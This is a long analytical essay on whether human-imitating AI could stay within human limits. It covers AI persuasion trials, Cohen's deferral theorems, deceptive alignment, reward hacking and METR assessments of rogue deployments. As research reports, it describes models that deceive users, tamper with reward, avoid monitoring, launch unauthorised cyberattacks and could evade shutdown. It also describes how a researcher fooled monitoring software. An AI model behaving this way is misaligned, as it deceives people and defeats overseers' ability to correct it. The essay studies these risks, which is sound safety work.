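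*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025) describes an experiment in which AI accounts posed as people on a Reddit forum where users invite others to challenge their opinions. The AI's comments changed the original poster's mind three to six times as often as typical human comments did. The researchers hadn't asked the forum's users for permission, and after an outcry they agreed not to publish the study formally. Although the users didn't know they were talking to machines, they had asked for arguments. A commenter on another forum pointed out that people who post on the Reddit forum tend to expect careful, well-researched reasoning, which may not be what persuades people elsewhere.

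Experiments on sustained deception are rare. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel and colleagues studied fraud in which criminals build a relationship with a victim before asking for money. They ran a small trial in which volunteers exchanged messages for a week with human operators and with an AI agent, without knowing which was which. The AI won more trust, and 46 per cent of participants did what it asked, compared with 18 per cent for the human operators. This is the published trial closest to what the leading project needs, because it combines deception, an action by the participant and contact over several days. But the request was harmless, a week is short, and the volunteers had no colleagues who had met the same person and could compare impressions with them.

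### Whether people are easy to manipulate

In *Risks from AI persuasion*, written before most of these experiments, Barnes (2021) argued that our ancestors gained a lot by manipulating others and lost a lot by being manipulated, so evolution should have left few easy ways for an untrusted stranger to change what someone does about anything important. The measured effects of propaganda and advertising were mostly small, which seemed to fit this argument.

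The newer results are compatible with this. AI changes opinions on policies in which most participants have no personal stake, and it gets people to donate pennies. The effects also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed their participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had vanished. Four to five months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

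However, the argument only limits how far a system can surpass people, so it doesn't rule out a system matching them. Confidence tricksters, recruiters and cult leaders get people to make disastrous decisions despite whatever defences evolution supplied. Barnes thought the main constraint was time. Friends and partners probably influence people far more than strangers do because they spend years together. Few organisations can give every target that much personal attention, but an AI could. It wouldn't have to change anyone's mind permanently, as long as the person trusted it enough to come back before the effect wore off.

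Barnes also proposed tests. To pass the hardest, an AI must have an even chance of getting a person to trust it above other sources for the next few days, after the person has talked to it for as long as they like. The person knows that the AI may lie and can fabricate videos. To pass an easier one, a personalised companion must have an even chance of gaining, within some months, about as much influence over someone's opinions as a charismatic partner would have. Barnes gave a 15 per cent chance that AI could pass the hardest test at least a year before it could carry out long-term strategic plans, and a 30 per cent chance for the easier one, but called the numbers "very made-up". Nobody seems to have published a trial of either test.

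Barnes thought persuasion might come first because a conversation lasts minutes or hours, so a system can be good at it without planning far ahead. Developers can also copy skilled people and get quick feedback. Barnes calculated that $100 million would pay for 30 million ten-minute conversations at $20 an hour. These reasons support Cohen's expectation that human-level manipulation arrives before the ability to take over the world, but they apply best to the short conversations that researchers have already tested. Keeping up a deception for months takes much the same long-term planning that Barnes expected to arrive later, so the harder the kind of manipulation the leading project needs, the closer that goal is to the dangerous general AI its rivals might build.

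Daniel Kokotajlo was also sceptical of sudden change. In *Persuasion Tools* (2020), he expected persuasion tools to improve gradually while defences improved alongside them, so that the balance would shift only moderately. But he saw ways it could shift further. A system that learns from millions of conversations gets much faster feedback than any propagandist ever had, and even a tool that made requests 30 per cent more likely to succeed would matter.

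The British experiment showed that warning people about a chatbot's aim works as a defence, and *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a little teaching about AI also gives some protection. Both defences depend on people knowing that an AI may be trying to influence them. Coaching the opposition has been less successful, judging by the debaters. A laboratory that feared infiltration could train its staff and check identities. Those precautions might well work better than warnings do in a survey, but no experiment has tested them against an AI.

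### Whether skill is what limits influence

Many researchers think that reaching people is harder than persuading them. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) separates receiving a message from accepting it. Most laboratory experiments measure only acceptance, because participants are paid to listen. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that one American firm sent more than 3 million messages to voters during the 2026 campaign and got about 35,000 conversations, or one for every 86 messages. If each conversation had moved the voter by 12.9 points, as in the British experiments, the average effect would have been 0.15 points per message sent.

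AI did not visibly change the results of the US midterm elections. Campaigns spent over $187 million promoting AI-generated advertisements before the vote, and foreign governments ran covert operations with AI's help, but CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway the US midterm elections* reports results close to what the polls had predicted. Three groups of accounts with links to China attracted attention mainly from one another. Tadepalli argues that if campaigns and intelligence agencies had superhuman persuasion, its effects should be visible by now, and he finds no evidence of them.

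That is a fair challenge to anyone who takes the laboratory results as proof of power over voters, but it counts for less against Cohen's plan. Advertisements aren't conversations, and an election involves millions of people who would rather not talk to a campaign. The leader's imitations would target a few thousand people at laboratories, in government and at the companies that supply them, and could spend months on each. These people are harder to approach than survey volunteers and have more reason to be careful, so reaching them would still be a problem, though a different one from reaching millions of voters.

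A 2026 forum essay, *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, argues that an AI would only need to be somewhat more persuasive than a gifted politician to take over a country through human allies, because people have taken over countries before. It answers the objection that those leaders were lucky by arguing that an AI could back many allies at once, wait for a crisis and drop the ones who made no progress. It also cites users who have damaged their lives after becoming attached to chatbots.

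Those cases show that long contact with a chatbot can change some people's behaviour drastically. They don't show that a system could choose the person and the outcome in advance, which is the difficult part. Barnes similarly argued that delusions are easier to bring on than a specific belief. One commenter added that cult leaders have relied on drugs, intimidation and group pressure as well as words. Another replied that an AI could recruit charismatic people to supply what it lacked.

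The historical argument is weaker for Cohen's leader than it seems. Many revolutionaries failed for each one who took power, and the successful ones had talents or circumstances that the leader's volunteers probably won't have. A thousand copies of one skilled volunteer can make a thousand attempts, but they will tend to make the same mistakes, unlike a thousand different politicians.

### Versions of the line that systems have crossed

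The table lists only comparisons with people, so a large effect with no human comparison doesn't count as a crossing.

| What the system has to do as well as people | Has any system done it? | When | Developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change opinions in one text conversation, against members of the public | Yes | About 2024 | OpenAI early on, others by 2025 |
| The same, against champion debaters | Yes | October 2025 to spring 2026 | Four, with their results pooled |
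| Raise small donations, against professional canvassers | Yes | First half of 2026 | Anthropic, the only one tested |
| Get people to click on a phishing email, against experts | Probably | Late 2024 to early 2025 | At least one |
| Win trust under a false identity for a week and get a small favour | Perhaps, on one small trial | 2025 | At least one |
| Change opinions covertly over several weeks | Unknown, as no trial included people | – | – |
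| Keep up a false identity for months among people who talk to one another | Unknown, as nobody has tried | – | – |

A pooled result for the four developers' models may not hold for the weakest of them. Chen, Kalla and Le compared seven models from the same four companies in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), using experiments with 19,145 people. The models did better than standard campaign advertisements, but Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least. Chinese developers may not be far behind. Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) reports that chatbots built on models such as OpenAI's GPT-4o and China's DeepSeek shifted voters' views in experiments in the US, Canada and Poland. Those experiments did not compare the chatbots with human persuaders.

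No single project therefore had human-level persuasion to itself for long, if at all. If one company was first, it probably led by months, roughly what one would expect from the general capability scores. A cautious leader can't treat this level of skill as an advantage over its rivals, because their models have it too.

The last row of the table best describes the plan and is also the slowest to test. Testing whether a system can keep up a false identity for six months takes six months, and having more chips doesn't shorten that. In the middle case above, with m at 100 weeks and r at 110, the leader had a window of 29 weeks, so a 26-week trial at the end of training would leave only three weeks. The leader could start the trial earlier on an unfinished version, but would then have to show that the finished version behaves the same way.

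## Checking that the system stays within human limits

A system could match a person on any of these tests and still be unsafe to run in large numbers. The plan assumes that the leader's imitations have roughly the aims and abilities of the people they copy, even in situations those people never faced. Cohen's 2019 design tries to ensure this by keeping real people available and handing decisions back to them when the system is unsure what they would do.

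### When to defer

Cohen's system keeps a long list of possible models of the household, each weighted by the system's current probability that it is correct. When a person chooses an action, the models that gave that action a higher probability gain weight. Before each new action, the system calculates how much information a person's choice would be expected to provide about which model is correct. If this expected information gain is above a threshold, ε, the system lets a person choose. Otherwise it picks an action itself, using the weighted average of the models' probabilities.

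The system defers only when the models on the list disagree. If a person picks restaurants by tossing a coin and every model agrees about that, the system can't predict the choice but has nothing to learn from the person, so it tosses a coin too.

The threshold also limits the system's error. Let p be the correct model's probabilities for the next action, q the weighted average, and w the correct model's weight. The expected information gain is the average of D(model‖q) over the whole list, counting each model by its weight. The correct model contributes w × D(p‖q), and no model's contribution is negative. If the total is below ε, then

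D(p‖q) < ε/w

If ε is 0.001 bits and w is one in ten, the error is below 0.01 bits. If w is one in a million, the limit rises to 1,000 bits, which is too loose to offer any protection. The rule is therefore reassuring only once the correct model has a substantial share of the weight.

Dai noticed that such a system could contradict itself. It might say the weather was good while using one model, then say it was bad a moment later while using another. Cohen proposed drawing one model and keeping it until a person next chose an action. What the system said after a person's turn could still contradict what it said before, which would make a false identity harder to keep up.

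### The version with proofs

Cohen and Hutter developed the idea formally with Neel Nanda in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. Their system works as follows:

1. Each model starts with a prior weight. After every action that a person chose, the system multiplies the model's weight by the probability it gave to that action, then rescales all the weights to add up to 1. Actions that the system chose itself don't count.
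2. The system ranks the models by weight and keeps the ones it will take seriously. A model stays if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and every model above it.
3. For each possible action, the system takes the lowest probability that any remaining model gives.
4. It picks actions with those lowest probabilities. If the models disagree, these add up to less than 1, and the system defers with the probability left over.

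Suppose an imitation receives an odd email, and three models are on its list.

| | Weight | Answer | Ignore | Report | Defer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 70% | 20% | 10% | – |
| Model B | 30% | 50% | 40% | 10% | – |
| Model C | 10% | 10% | 10% | 80% | – |
| System with α = 0.2 (A and B) | – | 50% | 20% | 10% | 20% |
| System with α = 0.05 (all three) | – | 10% | 10% | 10% | 70% |

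A smaller α makes the system more cautious because it considers more models. As long as the correct model is among them, the system is never more likely than the person to pick a given action by itself, so it won't do anything the person would never do. Counting the times it defers to the person, each action is at most twice as likely at any step as it would be with the person in charge.

Small differences could still add up over thousands of steps. The five main theorems limit the total, but all of them assume that the correct model is on the list.

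| Theorem | What it guarantees | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deferral becomes rarer. If you cube the probability of deferring at each step and add up the cubes for ever, the expected total is finite. | – |
| 2 | The correct model stays among those taken seriously for ever, with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is now its prior weight. | α well below w |
| 3 | The system's own choices approach the person's. | The correct model stays in the set |
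| 4 | The difference between the whole course of events with the system and with the person grows more slowly than time, so the average difference per step falls towards zero. | The same, and fairness |
| 5 | Events that would be extremely unlikely with the person in charge stay unlikely with the system. | The same, and fairness |

Fairness means that an action has the same effects no matter who chose it, and that the person behaves the same way no matter who chose the earlier actions.

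### How often the system defers

Cohen and his co-authors tested the design on an imaginary travel agent with three clients. For each restaurant booking, the agent intuitively decides which of four features, such as a Michelin star, the restaurant should have. Each client quits if her choices clearly stop matching their tastes. The system starts with about half a million models of her. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it deferred to her an average of about 487 times per run, or 1.5 per cent of the time, and no client quit.

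That percentage makes the task look easier than it was, because in five-eighths of the steps no client asks for anything and the system has nothing to decide. It deferred on about 4 per cent of the requests it did receive. The example also includes the correct model on the list from the start, which nobody could do for a real person.

The theorems' guarantees are far weaker than the example's results. If the half-million models start with equal weights, Theorem 1 limits the sum of the cubed probabilities to about 2 × 10<sup>50</sup>. Over 32,768 steps, the sum couldn't exceed 32,768 even if the system deferred every time, so the theorem doesn't rule out constant deferral. Theorem 5 would give no guarantee about an event unless the event's probability with the person in charge was below one in a number with more than 20 billion billion digits. The researchers call these weak bounds a limitation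 and suspect that better ones exist. Recording the person for a while first should help, because it eliminates many wrong models before the system acts.

Even if real deferral rates were as low as 1.5 per cent, the people would struggle to keep up with fast copies. A copy that decided 100 times as fast as a person would need one and a half people working full time to answer its deferrals. The copies would also tend to defer together, because a crisis that was new to one would probably be new to all of them.

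Later work addresses parts of this problem. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, proved that an agent that can apply what it learns to similar situations can earn high reward while asking for help less and less often, even when some mistakes are irreversible. When nobody is available to ask, an agent might decline to act. Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, showed that this can work when situations come at random from a fixed source. That condition excludes opponents who adapt to the leader's imitations. And if every situation is far from anything familiar, the agent has no safe way to find out where acting would help.

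### Models that wait to betray

Cohen presented the theorems to other safety researchers in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021). The inner alignment problem is that a learning process may select an inner optimiser, which predicts people well only until it has a chance to pursue its own goal. In Cohen's system, this would be a model on the list that matches the person perfectly for years and then gives a high probability to some disastrous action. It then disagrees with the correct model, so the system defers to the person. The person does something ordinary, and the model that predicted the disastrous action loses its weight.

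Each betrayal therefore requires one question, and Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, asked how many questions that would be. If a thousand treacherous models each chose a different moment, the system might have to defer a thousand times. Vanessa Kosoy, another researcher, sketched a simplified version in which the number of questions depends mainly on the ratio of the treacherous models' total prior weight to the correct model's. Christiano accepted the sketch for people who behave predictably, but thought that this ratio could well be 2<sup>100</sup> or more, which would mean more questions than any project could answer.

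Cohen expected the ratio to be small because a treacherous model has to work out both what the person would do and when to betray them. It should therefore need a longer program than an honest model and start with less weight. Christiano replied that a program can be shorter than one of its own parts, because it can generate that part from a compact description. They didn't settle this, and it's unclear how it applies to neural networks, since training one doesn't involve comparing every possible program.

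Evan Hubinger, who studies inner optimisers, at first objected that Cohen had assumed the problem away. He withdrew the objection, but still thought most of the danger came from differences between gradient descent and ideal Bayesian learning. Those differences are the main gap in the case for deferral. Nobody has a practical way to run Cohen's system. A leading project could train several networks and defer when they disagree, but networks trained on the same data may share the same mistake.

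### Whether imitation training would produce a dangerous planner

Without deferral, the leader has to rely on imitation training to produce something human. David Krueger (2019), in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, doubted that it would. People plan, so a good imitator has to learn to plan, but it may not plan exactly as people do. A person planning a project thinks only a few months ahead. A planner without that limit might be simpler to describe, so training might find it first, and it would have reasons to seek power that the person lacks. Krueger was quite uncertain how much this mattered and allowed that imitation mistakes might be harmless.

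In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter reply that people never plan optimally in this sense, and that even very careful human work is easy to distinguish from optimal planning. A predictor that predicted optimal planning would constantly be wrong, and it would be odd for one to predict human planning in most situations but optimal planning in a few.

This argument is convincing for planners with superhuman skill, because every blunder in the record is evidence against such skill. It is less convincing for a planner with human skill and slightly inhuman aims, because the record may contain few situations in which that planner would act differently from a human. One such planner couldn't take over the world, but the leading project intends to run a great many of them.

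Krueger also imagined networks learning in jumps. A network might learn to plan in general before it learned the limits people put on their plans, and might be dangerous until it did. The leading project could mostly avoid this danger by not using the system until training had finished.

Cohen had two other reasons for thinking that an imitation of a person would be safe even if it got the person's values moderately wrong. First, to know that its values differed from the person's, the imitation would need an accurate model of the person as well as its own values. Training would favour the accurate model alone, which is simpler and predicts better. Second, people pursue their aims lazily and with common sense, so an imitation with somewhat wrong aims should do the same.

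Yudkowsky argues that a system able to simulate people's reasoning about means and ends must contain that ability somewhere, and might use it for its own purposes. Cohen and Hutter answer that the system only needs to reason as people do, and that working out a plan inside the network doesn't carry it out. Their answer weakens once the network's output controls email accounts and bank transfers, because a computer may then execute the plan the network writes. But if the network imitates people accurately, that plan would still be one a person could have made.

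Their longest reply concerns deceptive alignment, an idea from *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019). The worry is that part of an imitating network might have its own goal and understand that training changes it when it predicts badly. That part would then let the network imitate people well throughout training, and pursue its own goal once the developers put the system to use.

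Cohen and Hutter first point out that the original examples involve reinforcement learning. They then argue that this inner part would have no reason to model a world that continued after the current prediction. During training, its only use would be to approve what the imitating part of the network had already computed. A fixed "yes" could do that just as well, so training should gradually put the inner part's parameters to better use.

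These replies are weaker for today's language models than for imitators in general. The models' training text describes how companies train and deploy language models, so the facts the inner part would need are available, although they don't give it a motive. Cohen and Hutter also say their argument becomes more complicated if different parts of the computation share parameters. Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, use the same parameters at every position in a text. Parameters that serve two purposes should still drift towards the one that training rewards, but nobody has shown how quickly this happens or whether it is complete.

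Cohen and Hutter put more trust in arguments that don't depend on how a network is built. The one that applies best here is that imitation training penalises inhuman behaviour wherever the record shows what a person did. This makes a purely imitative system much less worrying than a reinforcement learner, but it still needs to defer in situations missing from the record.

### Lost memories and unfamiliar situations

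Dai's objections apply even if the system imitates accurately. One is that an imitation running too fast for its trainers to follow would have gaps in its memory. Cohen supposed that the trainers might have time to review only about its last hundred actions, and he withdrew his earlier suggestion that the imitations could learn new skills from textbooks. He thought the imitations could still write code if they documented it well and if each action wrote a large piece of the program.

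Deferral also changes the people who answer, because they remember the decisions they have just made. If the system assumes they don't, it will predict their next decision wrongly, and Dai worried that it would have to keep deferring. Dai suggested telling the system whether a person had chosen the last action. Cohen agreed that this would work and added that the system could use the whole history of which actions people had chosen. This may fix the prediction, but it doesn't restore fairness, because the person still behaves differently after taking part. Theorems 4 and 5 therefore don't apply to people with ordinary memories. An outsider might notice that some replies take much longer, which would also break fairness.

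Dai also asked what an imitation would do if it worked out that it was one. It might find out while managing other imitations, or when someone asked about a childhood it never had. Cohen said that the system would call in the real people, and that well-adjusted people wouldn't respond to such a discovery by killing everyone. That is probably true. But a person answering on the system's behalf knows she is not a copy, so the leader would be training its imitations on her guesses about what she would do if she were.

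### Imitators that outperform the people they copy

Imitation doesn't always keep a system's abilities within human limits either. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a model only to predict moves in records of chess games. It sometimes played better than every player in the records when the researchers used low-temperature sampling, which makes a model favour its most probable moves. Suppose a hundred players each find the best move 60 per cent of the time and spread their mistakes over many other moves. A program that copies their mix of moves also plays the best move 60 per cent of the time, but a program that always plays their most common move plays the best one every time.

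*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) describes two more ways for an imitator to outperform its sources. It can draw on each expert in that expert's own field, and it can combine knowledge that no single expert has. A language model trained on the writing of millions of people has many opportunities to do both.

Cohen's design avoids the first effect by choosing each action as often as the people would, mistakes included, and it limits the others by imitating one household at a time. A leader could check this by comparing the system with its trainers. If it makes far fewer mistakes than they do or knows much more than any of them, it has exceeded their limits, even if it has never received a reward. To keep the system within those limits, the leader would have to give up some of the performance that makes language models useful.

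### What later training does to an imitator

*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) measures how far today's models have moved from human behaviour. The researchers collected 25.9 million responses from 208,021 participants in psychology experiments and compared how well language models predicted the responses before and after post-training, the stage that turns a predictor of text into an assistant. Post-training made the predictions worse in nearly every comparison.

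The average effect was small, at 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for those trained to reason. But it has grown over successive generations of Qwen, a Chinese family of models. For instruction-following models, it rose from 0.02 to 0.04, 0.13 and then 0.16, even though the underlying predictors got better at predicting people. The change was largest in experiments on language and reasoning. One likely explanation is that people make systematic errors in reasoning and developers train models not to.

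These figures don't measure safety, and post-training includes more than reinforcement learning, but they show that the assistants companies sell imitate people less well than the models they started from. Further training doesn't always make imitation worse. Centaur, which the same group trained on people's choices, predicted responses in new tasks 0.28 standard deviations better than its base model. The leading project could therefore keep training its system on human behaviour, although Centaur's trouble acting like a person over a whole task suggests that good predictions wouldn't be enough.

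A leading project might prefer to add some reinforcement learning and penalise the system for straying from the imitator. Companies often use a penalty based on D(agent‖imitator), which is large when the agent often takes actions to which the imitator assigns very low probability. Cohen and colleagues explain why this may fail. Suppose a person would never send a certain command, but the imitator is uncertain and gives it a probability of one in a thousand. An agent that sends the command one time in a thousand incurs no penalty, even though the person would never send it.

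A capable agent could exploit this much further. For any model of the person, there is another that behaves identically until some event that has never happened before, then does whatever earns the most reward. If the extra instructions take 50 bits, this second model has 2<sup>−50</sup> times the weight of the first. More data can't reduce that ratio before the event, because both models have made the same predictions. The agent can therefore wait for the event and then seek reward for the rest of its life, for a total penalty of at most about 50 bits. Recording more people barely helps, because there will still be simple events that have never happened before for a very long time.

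Cohen and colleagues had an agent write a teacher's side of a conversation while a language model wrote the student's. The agent earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive, and it had a fixed budget for departing from what the same language model would write as the teacher. It learned to say nothing, and the student then said nothing either, which the scoring system counted as neutral and therefore better than a complaint. Starting the silence used much of the budget but continuing it used almost none, so longer conversations didn't make the teacher more normal. Another language model preferred the original teacher to the agent in 85 per cent of comparisons when the agent had the smaller of two budgets, and in 89 per cent when it had the larger.

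A silent teacher is harmless, and the experiment didn't test whether a more capable agent would find a dangerous strategy. But a real language model did fail to rule out simple behaviour that hardly any teacher would show, and an agent took advantage of this. The researchers suggest using the more cautious imitator from 2022 as the base instead. As long as the correct model is in the set, that imitator's probabilities are never higher than the person's, so an agent that stays close to it also stays close to the person. The drawback, as before, is that nobody knows a practical way to build it.

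Reinforcement learning can also teach a model one kind of misbehaviour that leads to others. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes a November 2025 experiment by Anthropic. Researchers gave a pretrained model hints about how to cheat its reward system, then trained it on real programming tasks. A model that learned to cheat could go on to deceive people and sabotage work, and strictly forbidding cheating made the deception and sabotage more likely.

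In a later experiment, researchers trained a much larger model on 80 sets of tasks that they knew it could cheat on. In simulated tests it carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, tampered with its reward and tried to avoid monitoring. The researchers found no sign that it was trying to preserve itself or to gain reward beyond the task at hand, so it did not behave like an agent with a long-term plan to take control. They had chosen the tasks to encourage cheating, but the training still made the model willing to do harm to score well, and a leader would not want that in a system meant to resemble its volunteers.

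Ordinary development can also produce misbehaviour that tests miss. In September 2026, Anthropic assessed incidents in which its models had broken into outside systems during tests, and said its pre-release checks had not warned of misalignment that severe. It has since removed some training tasks that rewarded misbehaviour and thinks changes to training have helped, but it expects cheating to become harder to reduce as models advance. A leading project that adds reinforcement learning therefore can't count on its tests to reveal what the system has learned.

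### The cost of staying limited

Avoiding reinforcement learning would remove this source of trouble, but the system would then compete poorly because the quality of the demonstrations would limit its performance, as *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes. The chess results show that a system can perform slightly better than its demonstrations, but a leader that wants its system to stay within human limits has to prevent this.

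Dai proposed giving the imitations a separate predictor to make up for this. A predictor, which *Six AI Risk/Strategy Ideas* also calls an oracle, only answers questions, so a person has to read each answer and act on it, which is slow and expensive. If the imitations did this instead, the combined system could be fast and know more about the world than any person. Dai thought it would still be fairly easy to make safe.

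If people see the predictor's answer before they settle the question, the predictor may do best by giving answers that make themselves come true. Cohen worried that a powerful predictor might even get people to build a dangerous AI that would force the world to match the prediction. Dai's solution was to pick some questions at random, have people answer them without seeing the predictor's answer, and train the predictor only on those. This removes the reward for influencing people, as long as the scoring rule has no loophole. Cohen thought this reasonable but disliked relying on such a rule, and suspected that ordinary sequence prediction would work.

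The pair could exceed human limits even if the predictor is honest. Suppose a volunteer would produce a disastrous plan once in 10,000 attempts. An imitator that generates a single plan will almost never produce a disastrous one. If it generates 10,000 plans and keeps the one with the best predicted result, there is about a 63 per cent chance that they include a disastrous plan, which the imitator will choose if the predictor scores it highest. In the measure Cohen and colleagues used, choosing the best of 10,000 plans departs from the imitator by only about 8 units, less than the smaller budget in the silent-teacher experiment.

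Cohen and Hutter's basic safety argument is also weaker here. It relies on the fact that no person has ever taken control of humanity, but no person has had such a predictor. The leader could record its volunteers while they use the predictor, limit how many plans the imitations may test, and have a real person approve the unusual ones. All of this would add to m, and the limit on plans would remove some of the advantage the predictor was supposed to provide.

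## Telling when rivals' systems have become dangerous

Whether the leader has time for these precautions depends on how close its rivals are to dangerous general capability. The leader has to judge this mostly from outside its rivals' projects. People also call AI systems dangerous long before they think one could take over the world.

### Three levels of danger

A rival's system could be dangerous at three levels. At the level of serious harm, it can, for example, break into a company's computers without a person guiding it. At the level of survival, it can keep itself running while capable people try to shut it down, which requires holding on to computing power and either hiding or defending itself. At the level of takeover, it could take control from humanity if it tried.

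Cohen asked about takeover, and r in the estimate is the training a rival needs to build a system capable of it. But the leader may have to finish sooner, because its imitations would work largely on people, by persuading companies to stop and by watching their laboratories. Once a rival's system can survive on its own, persuading the company to switch it off may not be enough.

In Cohen's case, the leader finishes in week 80 and the rival could take over in week 110. The table adds invented dates for the other two levels.

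| Level | When the rival reaches it | Window |
|---|---|---|
| Serious harm | Week 50 | −30 weeks |
| Survival | Week 90 | 10 weeks |
| Takeover | Week 110 | 30 weeks |

If the imitations took 20 weeks to work, they would succeed ten weeks before a takeover became possible, but ten weeks after the rival lost the ability to switch off its own system.

### How long a task agents can finish

The best-known measure of how well AI works alone comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, METR records how long skilled people take over each of a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and runs each model about eight times on every task. It then fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. If t is the time a person needs, the chance of success is

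p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/T)<sup>β</sup>)

T is the model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and β sets how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer.

If T is 16 hours and β is 1, the model completes four-hour tasks 80 per cent of the time, but it reaches 99 per cent only on tasks of about ten minutes. A 16-hour horizon is therefore a poor guide to whether a system could avoid being shut down when one mistake would be enough to end it. It is a better guide to attacks in which hundreds of agents can try and only one has to succeed.

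METR's original 2025 figures showed the horizon doubling about every seven months. More recently, it has doubled about every four months, which is an eightfold increase in a year. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) updated the figures with longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities are still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but models remain weaker where a task calls for judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

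METR's earlier *Progress Report* (2026) found much the same pattern inside the leading companies. Agents completed software projects that would take experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. They did significantly worse when they needed strategic judgment, stealth or a good idea of what an opponent would do. Agents would probably need all of these to survive. They may also need them to take over, unless there is a technical route that requires little understanding of people.

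The horizon is also hard to measure for long tasks. In January, METR (2026) had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but it had timed people on only five of them and estimated the times for the rest. The upper limit on the horizon of one leading model, Claude Opus 4.5, was 2.3 times the central estimate. If the horizon doubles every four months, that gap equals nearly five months of progress.

Multiplying a task's length by the same factor doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty for AI, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. The tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 therefore added much less difficulty than the tenfold increase from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Anyone who extends the trend to tasks of several months is assuming that each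 further doubling will add about as much difficulty as the last.

Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks the charts greatly exaggerate what AI can do in practice. He compares them with records of how OpenAI and Google use AI internally, where work is messier and agents manage much shorter tasks. From June to October, the length of task that OpenAI's agents completed 80 per cent of the time grew far more slowly than the forecasts implied. This is a strong objection to using the horizon to forecast takeover, which would involve messy work against people who fight back. It is a weaker objection to using the horizon to forecast serious harm, because some harmful work, such as breaking into a computer, resembles the benchmarks in that the agent can easily tell whether it has succeeded.

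### Whether agents could keep themselves running

In a self-copying test, an agent has to obtain a model's weights, get control of another computer and start a working copy there. Hacking tests, such as UK AISI's simulated attack on a company, measure whether an agent can break into computer systems. Neither kind of test shows that an agent could keep running for long once people started looking for it.

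METR addressed that more directly in its first Frontier Risk Report, which covered February and March 2026. It examined whether agents running on the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a very small one, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it going if the company had made shutting it down a priority. By this assessment the models were below the level of survival in the spring, but METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

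A model's survival also depends on the company's defences. A METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving AI, and managed to disable or fool the monitoring software with modest effort. The software would have caught the researcher almost immediately if it had also monitored their notes and brainstorming. Today's models have to write out their reasoning to do anything difficult, so a company that reads this reasoning has a good chance of noticing a plan to evade monitoring. A careless rival might not read it. The same model could therefore survive at one company but not at another, so the leader would need to know about its rivals' security as well as their models.

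### How much AI research AI does

A rival that uses AI for its research could reach every level sooner. METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 trying to measure this effect. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had been improving on its main index of benchmarks 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this. It tentatively estimated that AI's help accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

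In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) notes that the result ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if the calculation includes other companies' models. Most of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it shares the weakness of the time horizon. Employees who used the best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive, but the company's progress only doubled. Either they overestimated the model's help, or much of their extra work didn't address what limits progress.

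Anthropic has a formal threshold for AI-driven acceleration of AI progress. According to Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the company meets it when overall progress is twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and automation is a plausible cause. *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, from 80,000 Hours, reports that Anthropic said in August that its models had not yet reached the threshold (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI). In early November, the company said in a financial filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, thinks Anthropic has already met it.

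The answer depends partly on how one reads the rule. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI supplied 80 per cent of the increase, AI alone raised it to about 1.7. That is too little if AI has to account for the whole doubling. If AI only has to be the main cause, the total of 1.9 is what counts, and it is so close to 2 that measurement error could determine whether the pace appears to have doubled.

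Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, explaining that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap for going faster. He may well be right, but a leading project trying to judge a rival would normally have far less evidence than METR had. It might not even know which models the rival was using. Anthropic's speed-up, for example, involved three models, trained between July and October, that it had not released.

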